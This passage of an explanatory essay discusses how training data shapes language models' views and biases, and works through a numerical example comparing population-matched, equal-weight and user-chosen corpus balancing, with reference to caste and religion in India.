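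Adding a little text late in training can have a large effect. In 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 80 short answers written to express chosen values. Human raters judged its later answers to be closer to those values, and its scores on capability tests barely changed. The Chinese state news that changed Llama 2's verdicts was also added late. By contrast, Yahia and colleagues compared changes to the whole pretraining mixture and found only small, irregular effects on stereotypes.

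These experiments didn't all measure the same thing, but a developer who wants different answers has little reason to start by changing the crawl. A developer can also leave the training alone and intervene while the model generates text. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) tests this approach on caste bias in models including GPT-2 and GPT-OSS 20B.

### Three different targets

Anyone who rebalances a corpus needs to know what the right balance is. Three common answers, which people often conflate, are to match the population, to give every group equal weight, and to let users choose a perspective.

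Imagine a country with three groups, A, B and C, which make up 70, 25 and 5 percent of the people. On some question, 20 percent of A agree, 60 percent of B and 90 percent of C. A crawl of a million pages contains 900,000 by A, 90,000 by B and 10,000 by C. If each group's pages reflect its members' opinions, and the model simply reproduces the mixture, the targets lead to these results:

| Target | Weights of A, B and C | Chance that the model agrees | Pages left if the developer only removes text |
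|---|---|---|---|
| None (the crawl as it is) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 24.3% | 1,000,000 |
| Match the population | 70%, 25%, 5% | 33.5% | 200,000 |
| Equal weight | one third each | 56.7% | 30,000 |
| User chooses | set by the user | 20%, 60% or 90% | 1,000,000 |

A model that matches the population will usually disagree, while one that weights the groups equally will usually agree, and neither is malfunctioning. Matching suits a user who wants to know what people in the country think. Equal weighting suits a mediator who wants to hear from three communities without the largest dominating, but it gives each member of C fourteen times the influence of a member of A.

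The last column shows the loss in capability. Equal weight would require discarding 97 percent of the text, and a model trained on the rest would be much less capable. The developer could instead repeat C's pages, but each would have to appear 90 times to match A's. Olmo 3's developers repeated even their best pages only about seven times.

Letting users choose a worldview requires no cuts to the corpus. But the model then has to learn to present C's view convincingly from only 10,000 pages, and it still needs a default for users who don't choose. Users also have to know what to ask for. When Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only for "a different" story, the Muslims missing from its stories about Uttar Pradesh did not appear.

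Even matching a corpus to the population, which sounds the most neutral, requires choosing which population to match. The General castes' share of the population is about four times as high in Uttar Pradesh as in Tamil Nadu, so no single figure is right for both states. Developers also have to choose which categories to match. They could give India's Scheduled Castes exactly their share of a corpus and still take all of those pages from men in two or three of the largest Scheduled Castes.
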